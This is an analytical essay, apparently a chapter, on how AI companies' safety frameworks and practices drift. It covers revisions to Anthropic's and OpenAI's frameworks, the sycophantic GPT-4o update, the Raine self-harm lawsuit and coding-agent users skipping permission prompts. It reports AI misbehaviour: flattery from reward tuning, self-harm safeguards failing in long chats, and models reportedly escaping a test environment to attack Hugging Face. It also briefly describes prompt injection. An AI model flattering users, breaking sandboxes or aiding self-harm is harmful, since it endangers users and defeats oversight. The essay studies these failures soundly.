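A legal minimum testing period would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because every company would have to wait. annawang proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new checkpoint with an auditor, and then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. The restriction would also cover use inside the company, where an agent can do harm before any public release. A fixed period would not guarantee good tests, since a company could leave the model idle for most of it. But managers could no longer shorten the wait to meet a launch date, and testers such as Apollo and UK AISI could have more time to investigate puzzling results.

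## How AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks

A company's safety framework is its marginal boundary in Rasmussen's model, so loosening it lets the company take more risk without breaking a rule. These changes are easier to trace than NASA's were because AI companies publish their frameworks and the revisions.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had one, as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI.

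### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and release. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL) and defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely open.

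Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of eight revisions. The table gives the main changes.

| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Every six months | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them | Looser |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests fixed in advance, with a sixfold buffer before the danger level | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from the danger level | Fixed tests can miss new risks, and nobody could predict the buffer reliably | Unclear |
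| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more tests and faster preparation | The level chosen in 2023 did not need ASL-3 | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Review all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | Looser |
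| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier by other routes | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Anthropic drops the pledge | One company cannot keep risk low if its rivals do not | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No regular report on overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models | More transparency | Tighter |
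| 3.2, April 2026 | Outside review of Risk Reports only in special cases | A trust that oversees Anthropic can also request one | None given | Tighter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | All regular staff see Risk Reports without redactions | At least 200 employees do | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Looser |

Anthropic also added thresholds in 2024 for models that speed up AI research, and in 2025 for models that could help a state's weapons program. Counting the rules that became looser or tighter is therefore a poor way to judge the overall risk.

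Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after missing a deadline. In October 2024, it disclosed on its page of policy updates that it had finished its latest tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Some of those tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

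NASA also departed from a limit in practice and then moved the limit. But Anthropic disclosed its lapse, and its reason for the change is plausible, since a hurried test can miss what a model can do. Whether the longer interval between tests improved safety depends on how the teams used the extra time.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) implied that the company would otherwise pause.

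Anthropic dropped this pledge because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the rewrite weakened its promises about future models more than its protection of current ones.

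In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties combined. By its own assessment, published in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

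Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop. Still, they thought that dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to release unacceptably risky models. An actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high but defended the release would have less effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

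### What nobody could measure in 2023

The best argument for revising the early rules is that companies wrote them before anyone knew what could be measured. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, and no rule from 2023 could have described in detail how to test for all of this.

By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a knowledge test does not prove that a model would help someone make a biological weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end.

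A company that keeps a rule it can't measure compliance with must either overstate its certainty or stop whenever a result is doubtful. Dropping the sixfold buffer was therefore sensible, because its precise number gave a false impression of safety.

The argument is weaker for the pause pledge, because uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is no reason to require less once it has. In biology, Anthropic responded to that uncertainty by applying ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its further reason for weakening the pledge was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible." A pledge to wait for such security could mean waiting indefinitely. Whether that would be good depends on whether Anthropic reduces risk more by stopping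 or by continuing to compete, and better tests would not settle this.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on April 15, 2025. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it made the change to focus more sharply on the most important risks, strengthen the requirements for reducing them, and give staff clearer guidance.

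The best-known change is to OpenAI's limit for releasing models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate protections. The old limit already took safeguards into account, because it applied to the risk that remained after them, so a very capable model with strong safeguards could pass under either version. OpenAI now has to judge that its safeguards sufficiently minimize severe harm, rather than bring a risk score down to "medium". The new requirement could be tighter or looser than the old one, depending on how strictly OpenAI makes that judgment.

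OpenAI loosened its rules on persuasion. Its 2023 framework tracked whether a model could manipulate people, and the highest level covered content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2025 OpenAI removed the category because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and watch for misuse after release. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI still had a responsibility to study the risk even if society also had to respond to it.

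In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safety practices before rewriting its safety framework. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training and stricter isolation and monitoring of OpenAI's models. In the same post, OpenAI promised to extend the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023.

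### What the framework requires of OpenAI

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how firmly the April 2025 text binds OpenAI. The researchers applied affordance theory, which studies how an object makes some actions easier and others harder, to the policy document. They classified passages by whether they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. In this scheme, people can work around everything except a demand or a refusal. The analysis covered three decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

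To see which risks the framework covers, the researchers compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories. OpenAI's framework includes requests for some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. It leaves the other 18 optional and does not require evaluation in any category.

The analysis also found that the chief executive has wide discretion. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and is responsible for funding the work. He can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The board's committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse a decision, but the analysis did not consider this a guarantee.

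Part of the result follows from the method. Almost no voluntary policy could "demand" anything in this sense, because the company can always work around it. Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. But the 2023 version already allowed this, and they studied only one version, so their analysis cannot show whether OpenAI's rules weakened over time.

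The finding about authority is more useful. NASA's safety staff depended for funding on the programs they checked, and OpenAI's safety advisers similarly depend on the executive who decides on releases. The same text would allow a cautious chief executive to run a strict safety process and a less cautious successor to run a lax one.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's first framework gave most of the technical work to a Preparedness team. The team was responsible for research, tests, monitoring and forecasts, and for combining the results in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group.

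In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied the report, telling the news site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." But the new arrangement is not in dispute, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks, and report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

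According to TNW, OpenAI called the change streamlining and made it before a planned stock market listing. The change may benefit safety, because specialists who sit with the engineers can act on a problem sooner, and because a central team can file warnings and forget them.

The risk is structural secrecy, in which each specialist sees only part of the evidence and could underestimate the danger of a model that can hack and also pursues its own goals. Jain may be able to combine the evidence, as the team's reports were supposed to do. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, after the reported change, so at least one serious warning still reached people who could act on it. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the work.

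### Clauses about rivals

Both companies' frameworks have allowed them to weaken their safeguards in response to a rival. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic broadened the clause that allows this. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it applied if any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, but said it would also press the US government to regulate the risk.

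OpenAI's 2025 clause applies when another developer releases a model with "high" or "critical" capability. The text, which Coggins and colleagues quote, requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm the release, judge that any change it makes in response would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune summarized the clause more simply, as permission to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

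These conditions prevent secret changes but could still allow large ones. Suppose, with invented scores, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 40. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 41 and still be more protective than its rival. It would have to argue that this adds little overall risk, which becomes easier once a less protected model is on the market. Even if several companies each made this argument correctly about their own model, the combined risk could still become large.

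In February 2026 Anthropic reversed its clause. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it now promises to delay its own until it has a strong safety argument. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will match them, delaying its models if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, though not necessarily by delaying a model.

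This shifts the burden of proof, as happened the night before the *Challenger* launch. Under the old clause, the strict rules stayed in force unless Anthropic could point to a careless rival. Now the promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals' models or safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack such evidence. The promise about being ahead may rarely apply, since Amodei says the leading US companies are only a few months apart.

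### Learning or normalization

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance when it revises its safety framework. Revisions that follow new safety information suggest learning, while revisions that follow competitive events suggest normalization. Under normalization, the framework's language should also become more permissive and its clauses about rivals more entrenched. They call this only a partial test and leave applying it to future research. Five changes show how the test performs.

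| Change | New safety information | Competitive pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Anthropic doubles its test interval | A year's experience of rushed tests | None cited | Learning, though Anthropic had also just missed the old deadline |
| April 2025: OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | None cited; OpenAI changed its criteria | Reports that month of shorter testing to keep pace with rivals | Leans toward normalization |
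| May 2025: Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | An argument about likely attackers, without a new finding | None cited | No clear answer |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Over two years of ambiguous test results | Fear of falling behind less careful rivals | Both |
| August 2026: OpenAI tightens its safeguards and begins a rewrite | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | The changes delayed OpenAI's own research | Learning |

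The test works best for OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to accept a delay after specific bad news. It works worst for Anthropic's revision of its pause pledge, which followed no single event because Anthropic was preparing for a situation that it said had not yet arisen.

Even with more cases, dates alone would not show whether rivals' releases prompt revisions. If rivals released important models at random, once a month on average, the chance of at least one release in the 30 days before any given revision would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. About five of Anthropic's eight revisions would then come within 30 days after a rival's release by coincidence.

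Competition can also make rules stricter. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then took more interest in the practices. A revision made for this reason would follow a competitive event but would not be normalization.

It may be more revealing to ask whether a company loosens a rule just as the rule is about to become a burden. Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. Its argument for the exclusion may be right, but Anthropic had a practical reason to find it convincing.

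### The threshold for automated AI research

The clearest case is the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI that does AI research. In 2025, a model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have had to explain in writing how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming more difficult and subjective.

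Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this lower threshold, along with the duty to write that explanation. The remaining threshold, essentially the old upper one, is met only if a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, more computing and better methods normally make models the equivalent of 9 times larger in a year. At double the pace, they would become the equivalent of 81 times larger.

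Anthropic then narrowed the meaning of "double" twice. In April it specified that the word referred to progress in AI capabilities, because doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. In July it added that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

The sequence resembles NASA's treatment of the O-rings, where the limit moved as the damage approached it. But Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not crossed the old threshold. It also did not use the new definition to avoid declaring that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic made that announcement on November 10, based on what it expected from future models. The evidence had been close enough that Anthropic could have justified waiting. METR calculated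 from Anthropic's August figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

Outsiders cannot fully check the decision because Anthropic has not published some of its forecasts, but they can see what it does next. The policy's plans for this threshold include keeping central records of all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for threats, and testing how well Anthropic's alignment checks work, but not pausing. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models on November 30. This went beyond the plans, which would not prevent Anthropic from resuming.

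## ChatGPT's safeguards and the pressure to raise use

OpenAI's safety framework covers severe harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. How ChatGPT treats a lonely or suicidal user depends more on how OpenAI trains the model and on the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Critics accuse OpenAI of weakening the safeguards in both to keep people talking to ChatGPT. The company admits that it made a training mistake in April 2025, but it denies that ChatGPT caused the death of a 16-year-old user that month.

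### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving ChatGPT's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together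 they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings count for 20 percent, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If another change raises the ratings' share to 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen no problem, much as nobody at the Zeebrugge ferry company could see how separate decisions combined.

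Before OpenAI released the update, its tests on prepared questions generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company's release process included neither a test for it nor the company's research on emotional reliance.

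OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call." By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers were in a similar position to Roger Boisjoly, who could not put a number on the danger of launching *Challenger* in the cold. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. If it keeps this promise, testers' unease will have more influence on future launch decisions.

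### Frequent ratings and rare harm

An A/B test can detect a small change in popularity while missing a large change in a rare harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 people try each version for two weeks. If the share who rate it well rises from 50 to 52 percent, the difference is more than six times its standard error, so the company can be confident it is real. If the new version also doubles the rate of some serious harm from 1 to 2 in 100,000 users, the company should expect half a case with the old version and one with the new, which is too small a difference to detect. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and among that many people the same doubling would mean 5,000 more cases.

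Harm can also develop too slowly for a short test to detect. A person may rate a chatbot highly for several months while coming to depend on it, so ratings can improve even as the person gets worse. OpenAI said in its first explanation of the update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

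Drift here happens through the model itself, because in reinforcement learning a company's measure of success helps to shape the product. At Alaska Airlines, pressure to save money changed the maintenance schedule but not the design of the screw. If OpenAI rewards replies that users rate highly, training moves the model toward such replies, and it may become more flattering without anyone deciding that it should. A badly chosen reward can affect every conversation, while a reviewer who skips a check affects one release or one approval. But the damage can be easier to reverse, since OpenAI could restore an old model in a day, faster than any company could restore an old safety culture.

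### The rules on suicide and self-harm

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC in October, alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm to get people to use ChatGPT more.

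The table sets OpenAI's wording beside the family's reading of it. The 2022 wording comes from the complaint.

| Version | What OpenAI told the model to do | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | The model had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| May 8, 2024 | Not encourage or enable self-harm; by default, let users feel heard, point them to help, and not change or quit the conversation | OpenAI replaced refusal with an instruction to keep users engaged |
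| February 12, 2025 | Not encourage or enable self-harm; offer support, and never change or quit a conversation about mental health | OpenAI weakened the rules again by taking self-harm off its list of disallowed content |

The family's lawyers are right that OpenAI began telling the model to stay in conversations with users who said they were suicidal, and that the 2025 list of disallowed content did not include self-harm. But the 2022 guidelines did not clearly require the model to refuse those users if they asked for nothing harmful.

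The claim that engagement became the "primary directive" does not match the text of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. In the first version (2024), the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a rule that neither users nor developers can override, while the instruction not to quit the conversation is a default that they can override. The February version (OpenAI, 2025) still gives the ban the highest level of authority and the instruction to stay a lower one. Both versions include an example in which the model refuses to describe suicide methods. The family's lawyers nevertheless say in their summary, *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), that the February revision reduced the ban to an instruction to "take care."

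OpenAI also had a reason for the change unrelated to engagement. A flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and the February version gives "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" as an example of a bad reply. When OpenAI announced that revision, it said no idea should be off limits for discussion unless the model was causing significant harm.

The ban is harder to keep when the model stays in the conversation, because it has to get every reply right instead of a single refusal. That is a better argument for the family than the claim that OpenAI removed the ban. If a model broke the ban in 1 of every 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1 percent over 10 replies and 63 percent over 1,000.

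The dates of the rules do not show when ChatGPT's behavior changed. OpenAI intended the Model Spec to guide the people who create training data, but had not yet used the document in that form when it published the first version, as SiliconANGLE (2024) also reported. Parts of the document came from earlier training guidelines. An instruction published in May 2024 could therefore have influenced the model before that month, after it, or hardly at all.

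According to the lawyers' summary, Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. These figures, if accurate, show a teenager in growing danger, but they don't establish that the February revision caused the increase. His condition could have worsened for other reasons, and the revised rules may not yet have affected the model he was using.

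### What happens in long conversations

OpenAI admitted on August 26, 2025, the day the family sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In a passage the complaint quotes, the company said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violated its safeguards.

Test results that OpenAI published that month are consistent with this. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but its score fell to 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The longer tests may also have contained harder questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. But the perfect score gave little assurance about the way Raine used ChatGPT.

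OpenAI answered the lawsuit in court on November 25, 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT." OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

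OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals and the family's account of harmful replies could both be accurate. A safeguard can work 100 times and still fail at a critical moment, and OpenAI itself describes a chatbot that gives good advice early in a long conversation and bad advice later. Whether the replies caused Raine's death is a separate question that depends on his history and on what else might have helped him.

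### What OpenAI measured and what it aimed for

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said of OpenAI that "their whole goal is to increase engagement" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Gizmodo). In its complaint, the family links this goal to competition with Google and to the launch of GPT-4o, which came five days after the first Model Spec and followed safety tests compressed into a week. The family also alleges that OpenAI designed the model's memory, humanlike manner and flattery to make users depend on it.

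OpenAI's account supports part of this. The company says its A/B tests compare ratings, users' preferences between replies, and usage patterns, so usage was part of the evidence it considered when deciding whether to release an update. But this doesn't show that OpenAI set a target for usage, or that it chose its suicide rules to meet one. To establish the family's claim about motive, a court would need something like a memo showing that staff recommended a stricter rule and managers rejected it because people would use ChatGPT less.

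Usage figures can affect decisions even without a target. A chart can show a fall in daily use after a safety change, but not the people the change protected. The safety programs that Rasmussen expected companies to cut have the same imbalance. A company could reduce it by reporting a measure of harm, such as how often the model breaks the self-harm ban after 100 messages, beside each measure of use.

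### Later protections and the state lawsuits

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the Raine lawsuit. That December, it added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. The principles, which the American Psychological Association reviewed in an early draft, put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which address the weakness in OpenAI's single-question tests. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards, followed in August 2026.

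On October 14, 2025, however, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some restrictions and allow erotic conversations. That change concerned a different kind of content, but the family's lawyers argue that it would deepen the emotional bonds that make ChatGPT dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that their attorneys general accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. The states also allege that this design encourages people to spend more time using ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They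 want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is compatible with very heavy use by a few teenagers. If 99 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day and one spends six hours, the average is 13.5 minutes.

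The states are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT's safety. A court could rule against the company without deciding how the product became unsafe or whether that happened gradually. A separate investigation by 42 states may address those questions more directly. It covers user engagement as well as safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

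### Unnoticed steps or deliberate choices

The April launch was a deliberate decision, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that it knowingly accepted the harm. The company weighed a vague warning against favorable numbers and relied on the numbers. This is closer to Vaughan's account of NASA than to the "amoral calculator" explanation she argued against. The gradual change came earlier, as people began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which moved the boundary of safe performance. OpenAI says it saw less of this a year before and had not made it a primary focus. The safety tests that could block a release still dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also tested answers about suicide and health.

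The self-harm rules were also deliberate, since OpenAI wrote and published them. The two sides dispute why it did so and whether the rules made ChatGPT more dangerous. The family has a legal reason to emphasize intent. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the amended complaint changed the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. OpenAI has an equally strong reason to describe any failure as an unforeseen technical limit.

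The gap between the written ban and the model's behavior in long conversations looks more like drift than the rewriting does, because the ban stayed in force and tests on single questions suggested that the model's answers complied with it. But drift is a change over time, and one low score for GPT-4o does not show that earlier models did better. Testing successive models in the same long conversations would show whether the safeguard had weakened or never worked well.

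OpenAI said it had learned "over time" that long conversations could weaken its safeguards, but it gave no date. It had some reason to suspect this before GPT-4o, because Microsoft had already blamed long sessions for Bing Chat's strange replies. If OpenAI's managers knew before releasing GPT-4o that the self-harm safeguard failed in long conversations, and went ahead because such conversations were popular, they knowingly put vulnerable users at risk. If they relied on the single-question tests and learned of the failure from later reports, they made a mistake that those tests had failed to detect.

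## How users of coding agents reduce their own checks

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software, and its users largely decide for themselves how closely to check it. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions one by one. How much safety they lose depends on how well those approvals caught problems and on what the users do instead.

### Permission prompts and how users avoid them

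Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve every file change and every shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, and it can do anything from listing files to erasing them. The agent showed the proposed action and waited for an answer. Users have several ways to avoid these prompts:

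- They can click "don't ask again" when they approve a command.
- They can write an allow-rule, which lets every command that matches a pattern run without a prompt.
- They can start the agent in bypass mode, which turns off all prompts. The setting's name includes the words "dangerously skip permissions."
- They can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

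Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. By Anthropic's count, 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python. A rule for Python is hardly safer than one for any shell command, because a Python program can also delete files or send data to a stranger. Users with such a rule still see some prompts, and may wrongly assume that these cover the dangerous actions. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

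### Approval and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Staff could not read the sessions for privacy reasons, so Anthropic relied on usage records and had Claude classify what happened. Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

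The gradual rise in automatic approval looks like practical drift, but it does not prove that individual users became less careful. Anthropic published the study five months after the first of these people signed up, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much each changed.

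Users save considerable effort by checking less, which in Rasmussen's terms is a steep effort gradient. In a separate report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Someone who uses it that much may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in its earlier account of auto mode. The rate alone does not show carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97 percent if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. This suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts, but the evidence is weak because people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

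Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People seemed to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People check complex work less because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

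### Rehberger's warning

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's normalization of deviance to these habits. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) quotes his argument that companies increasingly let a language model's output trigger consequential actions, even though the model will not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, Rehberger argues, companies relax or drop human oversight, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

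Rehberger was especially concerned about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the problem before an attack caused serious economic harm. In January 2026, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. He admitted that he ran agents "practically as root", with almost full control of his computer, and felt reassured each time nothing happened. He also conceded that he had predicted a major prompt injection attack every six months and been wrong every time.

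His predictions may have failed because the danger was smaller than he thought, or the lack of accidents may be misleading, as it was at NASA. An accident-free record is even harder to interpret when the hazard is an attacker. Cold weather did not depend on how valuable the shuttle was, but a criminal may ignore coding agents until enough of them have access to something worth stealing.

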